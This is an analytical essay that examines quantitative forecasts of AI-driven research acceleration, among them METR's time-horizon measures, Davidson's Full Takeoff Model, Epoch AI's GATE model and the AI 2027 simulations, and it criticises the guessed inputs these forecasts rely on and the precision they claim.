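The effect of a σ below 1 also depends on whether better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu assume they do not, and show that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, growth then explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. But if doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers,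 both inputs grow together, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1. This does not apply to experiments that have to match the size of the largest models, because a more efficient algorithm increases the effective size of those models by the same proportion.

In Whitfill and Wu, compute means the compute used for training runs and experiments. A separate σ measures how well AI researchers can replace human ones across different research tasks, and Tadepalli says that no estimate of it exists. Modellers have used values between 0.5 and 0.67, taken from studies of how machines replace workers in the whole economy.

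### Measuring what AI systems can do

A model in which capability drives research also needs a scale for capability. Many forecasters use the time horizon devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In METR's figures of January 2026, which Tadepalli uses, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The horizon therefore grew 3.6-fold a year over the longer period and 6.9-fold over the shorter, so the choice of starting date matters more than the statistical error in either figure.

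Neither interval covers uncertainty about the tasks themselves. METR's collection has 228 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and 66 of them take people less than a minute. Of the other 162, only 96 have lengths measured by timing people who completed them, and three-quarters of those take less than 1.3 hours. METR estimates that 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but it has measured times for only five of these, the longest of which is 18.5 hours. Once a system can finish most of the short tasks, its horizon therefore depends on a small number of long ones, most of which have estimated lengths.

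The measured lengths may be too short as well. METR calculates them from successful attempts only, although nearly 40% of human attempts failed in the collection that supplied most of the tasks. It also paid people a bonus for speed. If every length were too short by the same percentage, the horizon would be too low but its growth rate would be right. If the bias grew with task length, the growth rate would be distorted too.

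METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. They have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. METR scored them on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task had only 3.2 of these. Systems could therefore improve faster on these tasks than at research.

To use the horizon in a growth model, a modeller has to convert it into an amount of research that AI can do. Tadepalli does this by estimating how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. When he fits this pattern to the 15 tasks of more than four hours, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. When he includes all tasks of more than one hour, the estimate drops to about 30%. He then has to remove the part of the horizon trend that came from more compute, and he attributes 46% of the trend to software, with a range of 31% to 71%.

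Cunningham and colleagues prefer the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and so avoids relying on a single set of tasks. But a point on the index has no fixed meaning in terms of research. They still have to find out how much more an organisation discovers when its AI gains a point, and they say they have almost no evidence on that.

In 2026, Favaro and Wright, at the AI company Anthropic, published a more direct measurement. They divided the company's model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. This is much closer to what a takeoff model needs, but Anthropic released only the overall shares, not the list of tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or fit a model to them.

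### How much does AI speed up research?

In early 2025, METR studied AI's effect on productivity by recruiting 16 experienced programmers who worked on large, established open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. On average, they took longer on tasks where AI was allowed, which few people expected.

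Random assignment makes this strong evidence about those programmers, tasks and tools, but it is much weaker evidence about AI research in 2026. The programmers knew their projects very well, METR had asked them for tasks of no more than about two hours, and the AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date.

METR ran a larger follow-up with 57 programmers in late 2025, but Tadepalli excludes it because METR itself reported problems. Participants submitted tasks selectively, and their time records were unreliable. If they held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, the study would understate AI's benefit.

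Later figures are much higher and come from weaker methods. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, respondents put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported about fourfold gains in the document that accompanied its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company also says its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues find the upward trend clear but the size of the gains hard to interpret, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

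These numbers measure different things. Lines of code can increase without a matching increase in useful discoveries, especially if AI writes longer programs. Survey results depend on how well people can estimate the time their work would have taken without AI. A company that sells AI also has a commercial interest in reporting a high figure, although that does not make the figure wrong.

Even an accurately measured fourfold gain for individual workers would raise research effort less than fourfold. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and AI makes only that half four times faster. The same work then takes 62.5% of the original time, so they get 1.6 times as much done. Research also needs compute, which reduces the gain further. A 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour keeps that share of spending (a σ of 1), even a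 true fourfold rise in labour raises research effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. With a smaller σ, the gain would be smaller.

### From small changes to a thousandfold one

All these measurements come from a world in which people do most of the research. A takeoff model applies them to a world in which the supply of research labour may be thousands of times larger, and an elasticity measured over small changes may not hold over such a large one.

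In 2025, Matthew Barnett estimated what would happen to the economy if AI took over work that people can do remotely. He counted about a third of tasks as remote. He estimated σ, which measures how easily remote work can replace other work, mainly from the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people suddenly moved online. In his optimistic case, σ was 10 and a thousandfold increase in remote workers raised output about 300-fold. In his pessimistic case, σ was 0.5 and output rose only 1.5- to 3-fold.

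The pandemic is a poor guide to the optimistic case. The jobs that moved online were the ones that suited it best, so we can infer little about other jobs from their success, and government spending was supporting the economy at the same time. A more basic problem is that σ can fall as one input becomes more abundant, so even an estimate that was exactly right for those years may not hold later.

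For example, suppose each unit of research has two steps, one that needs a unit of compute and one that can use a unit of either compute or labour. A laboratory with 100 units of compute and 20 units of labour can complete 60 units of research, using 60 units of compute for the first step and the other 40, plus all its labour, for the second. If its labour doubles to 40, it can move 10 units of compute from the second step to the first and complete 70 units of research.

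| Labour | Research completed | Research expected if the early pattern continued |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 10,050 |

Labour and compute are perfect substitutes up to 100 units of labour, beyond which extra labour adds nothing. This limit could not be detected from data in that range, however plentiful. Increasing labour a thousandfold from the starting point raises research by two-thirds, whereas extrapolating the early pattern would predict a 168-fold rise.

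A serious reply from people who use such estimates is that the observed range is already wide, since the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck along the way, but progress continued. When a reader made this argument in the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson found it "pretty compelling" against the simple model in his post. He concluded that σ should be above about 0.83 within such a model.

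The reply works best for total compute. Researchers a decade ago each had far less compute than they have now, so a future in which AI researchers greatly outnumber the available chips would resemble the past in that respect. But the largest models were also small then, so a researcher with little compute could still run experiments close to their size. Davidson accepts that the argument is weaker if research needs experiments near the frontier. A large number of AI researchers sharing today's chips would have to study today's much larger models, and the field has never had that much labour for each near-frontier experiment it could run.

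## How far do the large AI growth simulations depend on guessed inputs?

The difference between past conditions and those of a takeoff matters most for simulations that cover the whole economy. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE, 2025) both connect AI research to investment, chip production and world output. Some of their inputs come from historical data, but the inputs that determine when AI takes over most work cannot, because nothing like that has happened yet.

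### One trip round Davidson's loop

The Full Takeoff Model runs in time steps, and each step goes once round a loop that begins and ends with investment. Davidson assumes that labour for AI software research initially grows by about 20% a year, and labour and equipment for chip research by about 4%. He assumes that investors "wake up" when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, meaning that organisations could automate those tasks within a year and would profit from doing so. The growth rates then rise to 25% and 17%. After that, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

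In the model, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings in the amount of computation a dollar buys. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces 1.25 doublings in software efficiency, so r is 1.25. The model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run from chip performance, software efficiency and spending, then uses it to determine the share of tasks that AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is that a run equivalent to 10^32 calculations with 2020 algorithms would produce AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and a run equivalent to 10^36 would produce AI that can do all of them. The largest run when he wrote was about 3 × 10^24.

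Automation then raises output in the economy and in both kinds of research, so the next step has more money and faster progress. The need for machines and laboratories limits this growth. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers without extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and chip research about a hundredfold. His longer *Takeoff speeds report* puts the increase in world output at about fourfold.

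He fitted only the two research laws to historical data, and even for those he had to choose which series to use. Most measurements he found showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he assumed 2.5 years to be conservative about progress towards fully general AI. A faster rate would have brought full automation forward by two to five years. He based spending after the wake-up on analogies, including wartime munitions production and American defence and space research after the Second World War.

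### The gap that sets the length of takeoff

Takeoff in Davidson's model runs from 20% automation to full automation. Its length depends most on the training compute needed for full automation, and second most on the ratio between that requirement and the one for 20% automation. Davidson calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is a single calculation). His best guess is 10,000, based on 10^36 FLOP for full automation and 10^32 for 20%.

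The length of takeoff is roughly this gap in effective compute divided by the rate at which effective compute grows. Without help from AI, Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. Delays and bottlenecks in the full simulation lengthen this to about 12 years, and AI's help with research then shortens it to about five.

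A simple model explains most of that last cut. Suppose a share x of research tasks still needs people. They all move to those tasks, so research goes 1/x times as fast as it would without AI. Measure the journey from no automation to full automation as one unit, which would take one unit of time at the unassisted pace. The last 80% of it then takes 0.8 units without AI's help. With it, the time is the sum of x over the remaining distance:

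∫ x dx, from 0 to 0.8 = 0.8² / 2 = 0.32

Takeoff is therefore 2.5 times shorter, roughly matching the simulation. The calculation assumes that automation advances evenly with each order of magnitude of effective compute, and it uses no data on AI.

There is much less support for the size of the gap. Davidson collected several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Suggested gap (orders of magnitude) |
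|---|---|---|
| Limits of today's AI | 300 times more compute would not be enough for 20% of tasks | below about 9 |
| Progress between language models | GPT-3 took about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and crossing the gap might take two such improvements | about 5 |
| Brain size | A brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points, so one ten times larger might add 120 | about 2 |
| Length of tasks in training | Learning from month-long tasks could cost far more than learning from ten-second ones | above 5 |
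| Difficulty of automating part of a job | AI good enough to be worth installing may be nearly good enough to do everything | smaller |

He describes the brain-size calculation as "extrapolating heroically" and settles on four overall.

A reviewer he consulted objected to how he combined these figures, arguing in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that several of them are lower bounds and should not be averaged. If one measurement shows that a wall is at least two metres high and another shows at least five, the wall must be at least five metres high, so the average of three and a half is too low. The reviewer also doubts that progress within one field is good evidence of the gap's size, because the gap depends on how much harder the hardest jobs are for AI than the easiest. For example, AI had passed the best human players at some games before it could begin on many ordinary jobs.

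Davidson accepts part of this in his full report, where he calls the brain-size and single-field figures low-end estimates. But his best guess of four for the gap is still below two of the entries in his table. With a gap of eight, the top of his range, the simple calculation without AI's help would give a takeoff of more than 17 years instead of eight years. The same reviewer thought a much faster takeoff quite likely, because a new technique might make AI suddenly more capable in a way the model cannot represent.

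If the requirement for full automation stays at 10^36, a larger gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, which surprises many users of the model. The larger gap lowers the requirement for 20% automation, so useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

### What the simulations vary, and what they leave fixed

The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AI that could automate all cognitive work, and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. Davidson's summary of the same model gives 2043 and 2.9 years. The medians are close, but the range around them is very wide. In the summary, a tenth of the runs reach such AI before 2030, and more than a tenth have not reached it by 2100. Takeoff lasts less than ten months in a tenth of the runs counted, and more than 12 years in another tenth.

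Those takeoff figures include only runs that reach full automation by 2100. Runs with very high training requirements are the most likely to miss that date and also tend to have slow takeoffs, so leaving them out makes the typical takeoff look shorter.

The requirement comes from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the compute needed for advanced AI from comparisons with brains and evolution. Davidson raised it tenfold because his target was harder. In his sensitivity analysis, he moved one input at a time from a conservative value to an aggressive one. The requirement had the largest effect on the length of takeoff and the effective FLOP gap had the second largest. These two inputs are also the furthest from any measurement. The next most important inputs were λ, which he calls the parallelisation penalty, and the returns to software research.

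The dates are less fragile than this suggests. The table gives the model's results for three combinations of requirement and gap.

| Calculations needed for full automation | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Year of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2050 |

A millionfold difference in the requirement moves the date by only 12 years, because effective compute grows exponentially and accelerates as AI helps. A singularity date calculated from p is much more sensitive, since changing p by 0.05 can double the time until the singularity. However, the requirement could plausibly be wrong by a factor of a million.

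Davidson's reviewer pointed out that varying one input at a time can also hide how inputs interact. In World3, for example, critics had to change three parameters together before the collapse disappeared. The reviewer suggested using Monte Carlo runs, which vary all the inputs at once, to measure how strongly each input and each pair of inputs affects the result.

One disputed input is λ, which sets how much additional research effort speeds up progress. Davidson's best guess is 0.7, so doubling research effort makes progress 1.6 times as fast. A reviewer preferred a much lower value, citing Tamay Besiroglu's estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. If λ is 0.1, doubling effort speeds up progress by only 7%. Lowering λ to that value moved the model's best-guess date from 2040 to 2045. With more aggressive settings for the other inputs, the same change delayed the date by only two years.

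This effect is smaller than one might expect from so large a change, but the test has a flaw. In the model, software progress on a steady path is proportional to λ multiplied by the returns on accumulated research. Cutting λ to a seventh without re-estimating the returns therefore makes the model predict only a seventh of the progress that actually took place. A fair test would change both inputs together so that the model still fitted the past. λ also may not describe AI help at all, because adding researchers leads to duplicated work, but doubling the speed of each existing researcher with an AI assistant doesn't necessarily do so.

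### An assumption inside the code

Some assumptions have no user setting. Users enter the requirement for full automation and the gap, and the model fills in the requirements for every other share of tasks. The code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. It puts the requirement for 10% of tasks one and a half steps below that for 20%, and the requirement for 5% two and a half steps below.

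A user might become more pessimistic about the hardest tasks, perhaps because robots turn out to need far more training. If she raises the requirement for full automation a thousandfold and leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged, the gap between the two grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, and each step grows from a factor of 3.7 to a factor of 10.

| Share of tasks | Original requirement | After the pessimistic change |
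|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 |

The easiest tasks have become about 12 times easier to automate, though she has learned nothing new about them. The wake-up therefore comes 2.4 years earlier, and so does the surge in investment. A critic who found this rewrote the code to keep the early requirements fixed, and takeoff in the pessimistic case lengthened from 8.6 to 11 years.

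Davidson argues that the two distances can reasonably move together, because if tasks are bunched above the 20% mark, they are probably bunched below it too. That is plausible as a default. But he also wrote that he expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, and the code makes it less than half as large. Changing the code to match his stated view moves full automation forward by a little over two years.

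The same critic objected more broadly to conclusions that Davidson drew from experimenting with the model, including that takeoff is unlikely to last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard to achieve. In the model, investment keeps rising and the hardest tasks need only more compute, so this conclusion follows. If those tasks instead needed data that no one had, automation could stall, investors could lose interest and takeoff could be slow even if the compute requirement were modest. The model's equations exclude that possibility, so its results are not evidence against it.

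Davidson responded to scepticism about the growth laws themselves by saying that he knew of no better way to predict progress from research spending. He accepted that someone might reasonably distrust all such methods. His wide ranges for the returns to research were meant to allow for a break with the historical relation, but they do so only if the break amounts to a different value of the same parameter.

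### Three years of evidence

Data since 2022 provide a partial check on the speeds Davidson assumed. The later figures in this table are discussed in the first section and the previous one.

| Quantity | Assumption in the model | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | grows 1.3-fold a year | 1.5- to 10-fold a year, often put at about 3 |
| Labour in software research | grows 20% a year, or 25% after the wake-up | 23% a year across the sector, but two- to threefold at leading companies |
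| AI computing capacity | new supply grows about 1.6-fold a year after the wake-up | the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year |

Software and chips have both grown faster than Davidson's best guess, and chips have also outpaced the rate he assumed for the period after investors recognize AI's potential. If efficiency triples each year and the largest training runs grow in line with the stock of chips, effective compute grows tenfold a year. A gap of four orders of magnitude would then take four years to cross without any help from AI, half as long as in Davidson's calculation.

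The simulation also gives growth rates for software efficiency and world output at various times before full automation, but comparing the two with actual growth implies conflicting dates. In the median results, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away and every 0.2 years when it is one year away. Efficiency that triples annually doubles every 0.6 years, so by this measure full automation should be less than two years off. World output in the model doubles every 21 years when full automation is ten years away and every 2.4 years when it is two years away. Actual output grows at about 3% a year and so doubles in about 23 years, which suggests that full automation is at least a decade off.

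The two readings cannot both be right. Davidson warned that output grows too fast in his model because it ignores delays in putting AI to use, which could account for part of the difference. The simplest explanation for the rest is that his starting pace for software progress was too slow. Either way, the model's relation between software progress and economic growth does not match the world of 2026.

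None of this tests the effective FLOP gap, because nobody has established how much effective compute corresponds to automating 20% of tasks. The fact that full automation has not arrived is also a weak test, because fewer than a tenth of the main Monte Carlo runs had reached it by now.

### GATE and investors who look ahead

In Davidson's model, investment jumps at the wake-up and then follows preset rates. He lists this as a limitation and calls the assumptions "hacky". *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment decisions inside the model. It combines a compute-based account of AI development with a framework for automating tasks and a growth model in which investors weigh present costs against future returns.

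According to Epoch AI's documentation, GATE keeps the loop between investment, compute and automation, but investors who look ahead can start it long before AI earns much money. Adjustment costs make it more expensive to expand an industry quickly than gradually, so spending on chips rises over several years instead of all at once.

When a model calculates investment from expected returns, the date of automation depends on how likely investors think success is and how much they discount future money. In an invented example, a programme costs $100 billion now and returns $1 trillion in ten years if it leads to full automation, and nothing if it does not. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the $1 trillion is worth $463 billion today, so investors should go ahead if they think the chance of success is above 22%. The threshold is 15% at a discount rate of 4%, and 31% at 12%. Modellers who calculate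 investment this way must therefore decide how investors value the future and what they know about AI, neither of which Davidson had to specify.

Historical data help estimate some of the other inputs, such as how fast computing gets cheaper. But they can't tell us how much compute it would take to automate the last tasks in the economy, and GATE, like the Full Takeoff Model, depends on a relation between compute and automation that extends far beyond anything observed. Epoch AI explains the default settings and lets visitors to its website change them.

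Potlogea and Ho (2025) write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model is meant to help economists and AI practitioners understand each other. They contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, with those who think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. In their simulations, surges in growth occur more easily than they had expected, and much larger investments in AI than today's would be justified.

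Reviewers have criticized the results from opposite directions. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts were astonished that the default scenario has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which is now less than three months away. World output normally grows by about 3% a year. At 23%, it would double in less than three and a half years.

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, written after about three hours with the paper and website, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He praised how GATE models AI revenue paying for new chip factories. But he thought it made "fatal assumptions" about the questions that matter most for takeoff, including how returns to software research fall near their limits and how much better AI gets at research as developers train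 it with more compute. In his view, these assumptions amounted to ignoring AI that works faster or better than any human. He also could not tell which of the model's many details affected the results.

The two complaints are compatible, because a model can introduce AI into the economy too quickly, by underestimating practical delays, and still leave out what superhuman researchers would do later. GATE's default lies between what the two camps expect, but that is not evidence for the default, since neither expectation has been tested.

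### The precedent from climate economics

The GATE paper describes its model as an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. In climate models of this type, economic output produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. Nordhaus, who had accused Forrester of measurement without data, built one of the best known, called DICE. Governments have used these models to put a price on the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide.

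The economist Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that economic models of climate change are close to useless for policy. He said that modellers choose some inputs, such as the discount rate, more or less arbitrarily, although these have huge effects on the results. He also objected that the function relating temperature to economic damage has no basis in theory or data at high temperatures, and that the models give no information about catastrophe, which matters most. In his view, they create an illusion of knowledge and precision. He repeated these criticisms in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), and argued that relying openly on expert judgement would be more honest.

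John Weyant, who had long worked with such models, defended them in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017). He argued that their projections show what would follow if certain assumptions held, and that the models have produced insights that would have been hard to reach otherwise. The economist Ben Golub makes a similar case for GATE in his review. He calls some of its assumptions about costs controversial, but says modelling has to begin somewhere and explicit equations provide "a starting point to argue about".

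Pindyck's points apply to GATE with little change. Like the damage function in climate models, GATE's relation between compute and the share of tasks automated determines the result, and the important part of it lies outside all experience. Greenblatt's complaint about superhuman AI corresponds to Pindyck's about catastrophe. However, a false figure from GATE does less harm, because governments do not use its output to set prices or regulations.

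The conditional defence works for GATE when the disagreement is about a setting. An economist who thinks adjustment costs are higher can raise them and see how much that delays growth. The defence fails for Greenblatt, who suspected that no combination of settings would represent his view. Users can only test assumptions that the model's equations can express, and some of the most important disagreements about takeoff are about the equations themselves.

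### The faults of World3, fifty years on

Of the four faults that critics found in the world models, the one that both simulations share most clearly is that they assume relations without data. Davidson is far more open about this than Forrester was. He gives reasons for his values and labels the guesses as guesses, and Epoch AI, which coded the model, lets anyone replace them in an online version, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. This openness makes his guesses easier to criticise, but they are no more likely to be right.

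As with World3, changing the Full Takeoff Model's inputs alters the numbers much more than the overall shape of the results. Almost every plausible setting eventually produces accelerating growth, but the date varies by decades. World3's shape was stable largely because of its equations, and Davidson acknowledges a similar tendency in growth economics, where standard models nearly always predict much faster growth if AI automates both production and research. The agreement among thousands of runs therefore adds little evidence that growth will accelerate.

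GATE improves least on its predecessor in its structure. It models investment better, but it still assumes that enough effective compute will automate any task. If some tasks require a new kind of algorithm or scarce data, modeling investors more realistically will not correct the forecast.

Davidson widened the simulation's percentiles by judgement to allow for sudden jumps in capability and for practical delays. His own final estimate gave a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years. Others dropped much of this caution when they passed the result on. Scott Alexander's widely read summary, *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, introduces the forecast as "about three years".

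## Did the AI 2027 models and their successor claim more precision than their data allow?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 with a story written by Scott Alexander, describes AI taking over its own research and becoming superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. A small group of forecasters had built simulations to support the dates, although none of them thought 2027 was the median year. Eight months later, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced those simulations and delayed the median date for fully automated coding by three to five years. Most of the delay came from the forecasters correcting their own assumptions, and only a small part came from new data about AI.

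### From a time horizon to a date

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters for AI 2027, originally built two models to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is AI as productive as a company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, with 30 copies of each working 30 times faster.

The simpler model extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time instead of 50%. The forecasters set this at 15 minutes in early 2025. Each then guessed how long the horizon would have to be for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real programming. They expected the next doubling of the horizon to take 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

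The forecasters gave about a 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. They gave a similar probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The simulation then shortened the wait to allow for AI's help with research. It multiplied each day's progress by a speed-up that grew as AI approached the goal. The speed-up for algorithmic research started at about 1.1, and halfway to the goal it was the geometric mean of its starting and final values. If the final speed-up were 10, for example, the halfway value would be √(1.1 × 10), or about 3.3. The code averaged this with a speed-up of 1 for compute growth, meaning no help from AI, so overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. This step applied to every curve, so even the runs labelled "exponential" accelerated.

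### Why the starting point hardly mattered

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique after working through the model's code. One of the main objections was to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time, then n doublings take:

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

The total time never exceeds 10T, however large n is. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This is the same finite-time blow-up as in the growth law for AI research, except that the horizon replaces A and p is about 1.15.

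The table is a worked example of how long it takes to reach Jurkovic's threshold from different starting points, before any speed-up from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 29 | 45 |
| 15 seconds | 16 | 37 | 71 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | just under 45 | 206 |

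One reader ran the full simulation with a starting AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work. Such an AI would be useless, but on the superexponential curve it is little more than a year behind the AI of 2025. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, because many of the runs used curves on which the starting point matters.

The same property hid a disagreement between the forecasters about what a superhuman coder has to be able to do. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This would put their dates 28 months apart if every doubling took the same time, but the gap is under eight months when each doubling is quicker than the last.

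The date on this curve depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage, because all the doublings together take the first doubling time divided by that rate. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and after 30 months if each took 15% less. The simulation drew the first doubling time at random but used exactly 10% shrinkage in every run, so its percentiles left out the uncertainty in the shrinkage rate. The forecasters had given no particular reason for choosing 10%.

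### Eleven points and six curves

They did give reasons for expecting some acceleration. One was that people seem to need fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. The critic doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones. Another was that horizons had recently grown faster. But that could have been a single step up to a new steady pace, or a temporary gain from training AI to work through longer tasks on its own.

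The forecasters' third argument for acceleration was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but correcting for this would make recent progress look slower. METR's graph dates each model by its release. If the delay before release used to be seven months and is now one, recent models appear closer to their predecessors on the graph than they were when the companies made them.

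METR's graph had only 11 data points. The critic fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable constants, and the curves fit almost equally well. The shrinking-doublings curve reached infinity before 2030, while the other accelerated more gently and gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. The critic then drew six curves that someone could defend by weighting some points more than others.

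| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the pace of 2024–25 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

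The critic did not endorse any of these. Some of the dates have already passed, but METR's tasks are too short to check them directly. A horizon of 1.5 months is about 250 hours of work, far longer than any task METR has timed people doing.

Even with perfect tasks, it would be hard to tell from the first year or two of data which curve is right. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, it reaches 4 hours after 18 months when every doubling takes the same time, and 7.2 hours when each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A few long tasks could create or hide a difference that small. After 36 months the two horizons are 64 hours and about five working years.

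The formula for the research speed-up can be checked by applying it to past years. For 2022, it gave a speed-up of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. By this formula, AI would have sped up progress by more than half since 2022, but Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. For the formula to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the speed-up from a superhuman coder would have to be just 1.17, which would make the feedback loop almost irrelevant.

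### The model the forecasters preferred

Lifland and Jurkovic put more trust in their second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It started from the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then extended the time horizon to a lower threshold than the first model used, and added delays for skills that the benchmarks do not cover, such as working on larger programs and coping without clear feedback. These delays came to about 24 months at the forecasters' best guesses, compared with 18 for extending the time horizon.

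The write-up included an S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which put the first date between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation did not use this result. Each forecaster instead entered a range by judgement, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. A reader who saw the curve could easily have thought the simulation depended on it.

The fit also required the forecasters to assume a ceiling, the score at which the S-shaped curve levels off, because scores from before the curve has clearly begun to level off cannot determine it. They set it a third above the best human score. When the critic instead estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve was already close to its maximum, which implied that AI would never match the experts. The forecasters replied that this ceiling was about 0.5, while known solutions already scored 1.0. They were right to reject that estimate,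 but it means the ceiling they used did not come from the data.

The estimate for one of the later delays was inconsistent with the rest of the model. The forecasters assumed that the horizon would be doubling every three months, but in a superexponential run the doubling time would by then have shrunk to a little over one month.

### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors. They withdrew the argument about release delays and accepted that the RE-Bench stage perhaps did not belong in the model. They also agreed they should have explained that the "exponential" runs accelerated and that judgement had overridden the RE-Bench fit. They paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes.

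Their most serious concession on presentation was about a graph they had posted on the scenario's website and on social media. It showed a smooth curve passing close to METR's data, with a caption describing each doubling as 15% easier than the last. The model used 10%, and no version of it had produced the curve. Alexander had called the curve AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo had described a new data point as consistent with it. Lifland compared the curve with simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it was not representative.

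They disagreed that forecasters should leave out important factors for lack of data. They also defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement. Lifland had by then updated the models, giving the shrinkage rate a range of values. The new median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, but the chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 was still 25 to 40% under the models. He put that chance above 10% without any built-in shrinkage of the doublings.

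Lifland replied that there had not been time to look closely at the critique of the research speed-ups, and that their effect seemed intuitively reasonable. The speed-ups later required the largest correction to the model.

Lifland also argued that their model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others see where the dates came from and improve on them. One reader objected that if forecasters choose a highly sensitive curve and set its constants by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Another reader saw the model as a check that the scenario did not contradict known trends, and thought nobody should treat it as the source of the authors' beliefs.

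The critique supports Lifland's case for publishing. An outsider found the fixed 10% and the faulty speed-up formula because both were in public code, and no one could have found them in an unexplained guess of "around 2028". But that doesn't show that the model's date was better than a guess. When the model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, Lifland's personal median was 2030 because he thought the model might have faults he didn't know about, and he later judged 2030 to be closer. Kokotajlo instead moved his own dates later because the modelling contradicted his intuition. Both judged an older forecast by a newer one, so neither case shows which method predicts events better.

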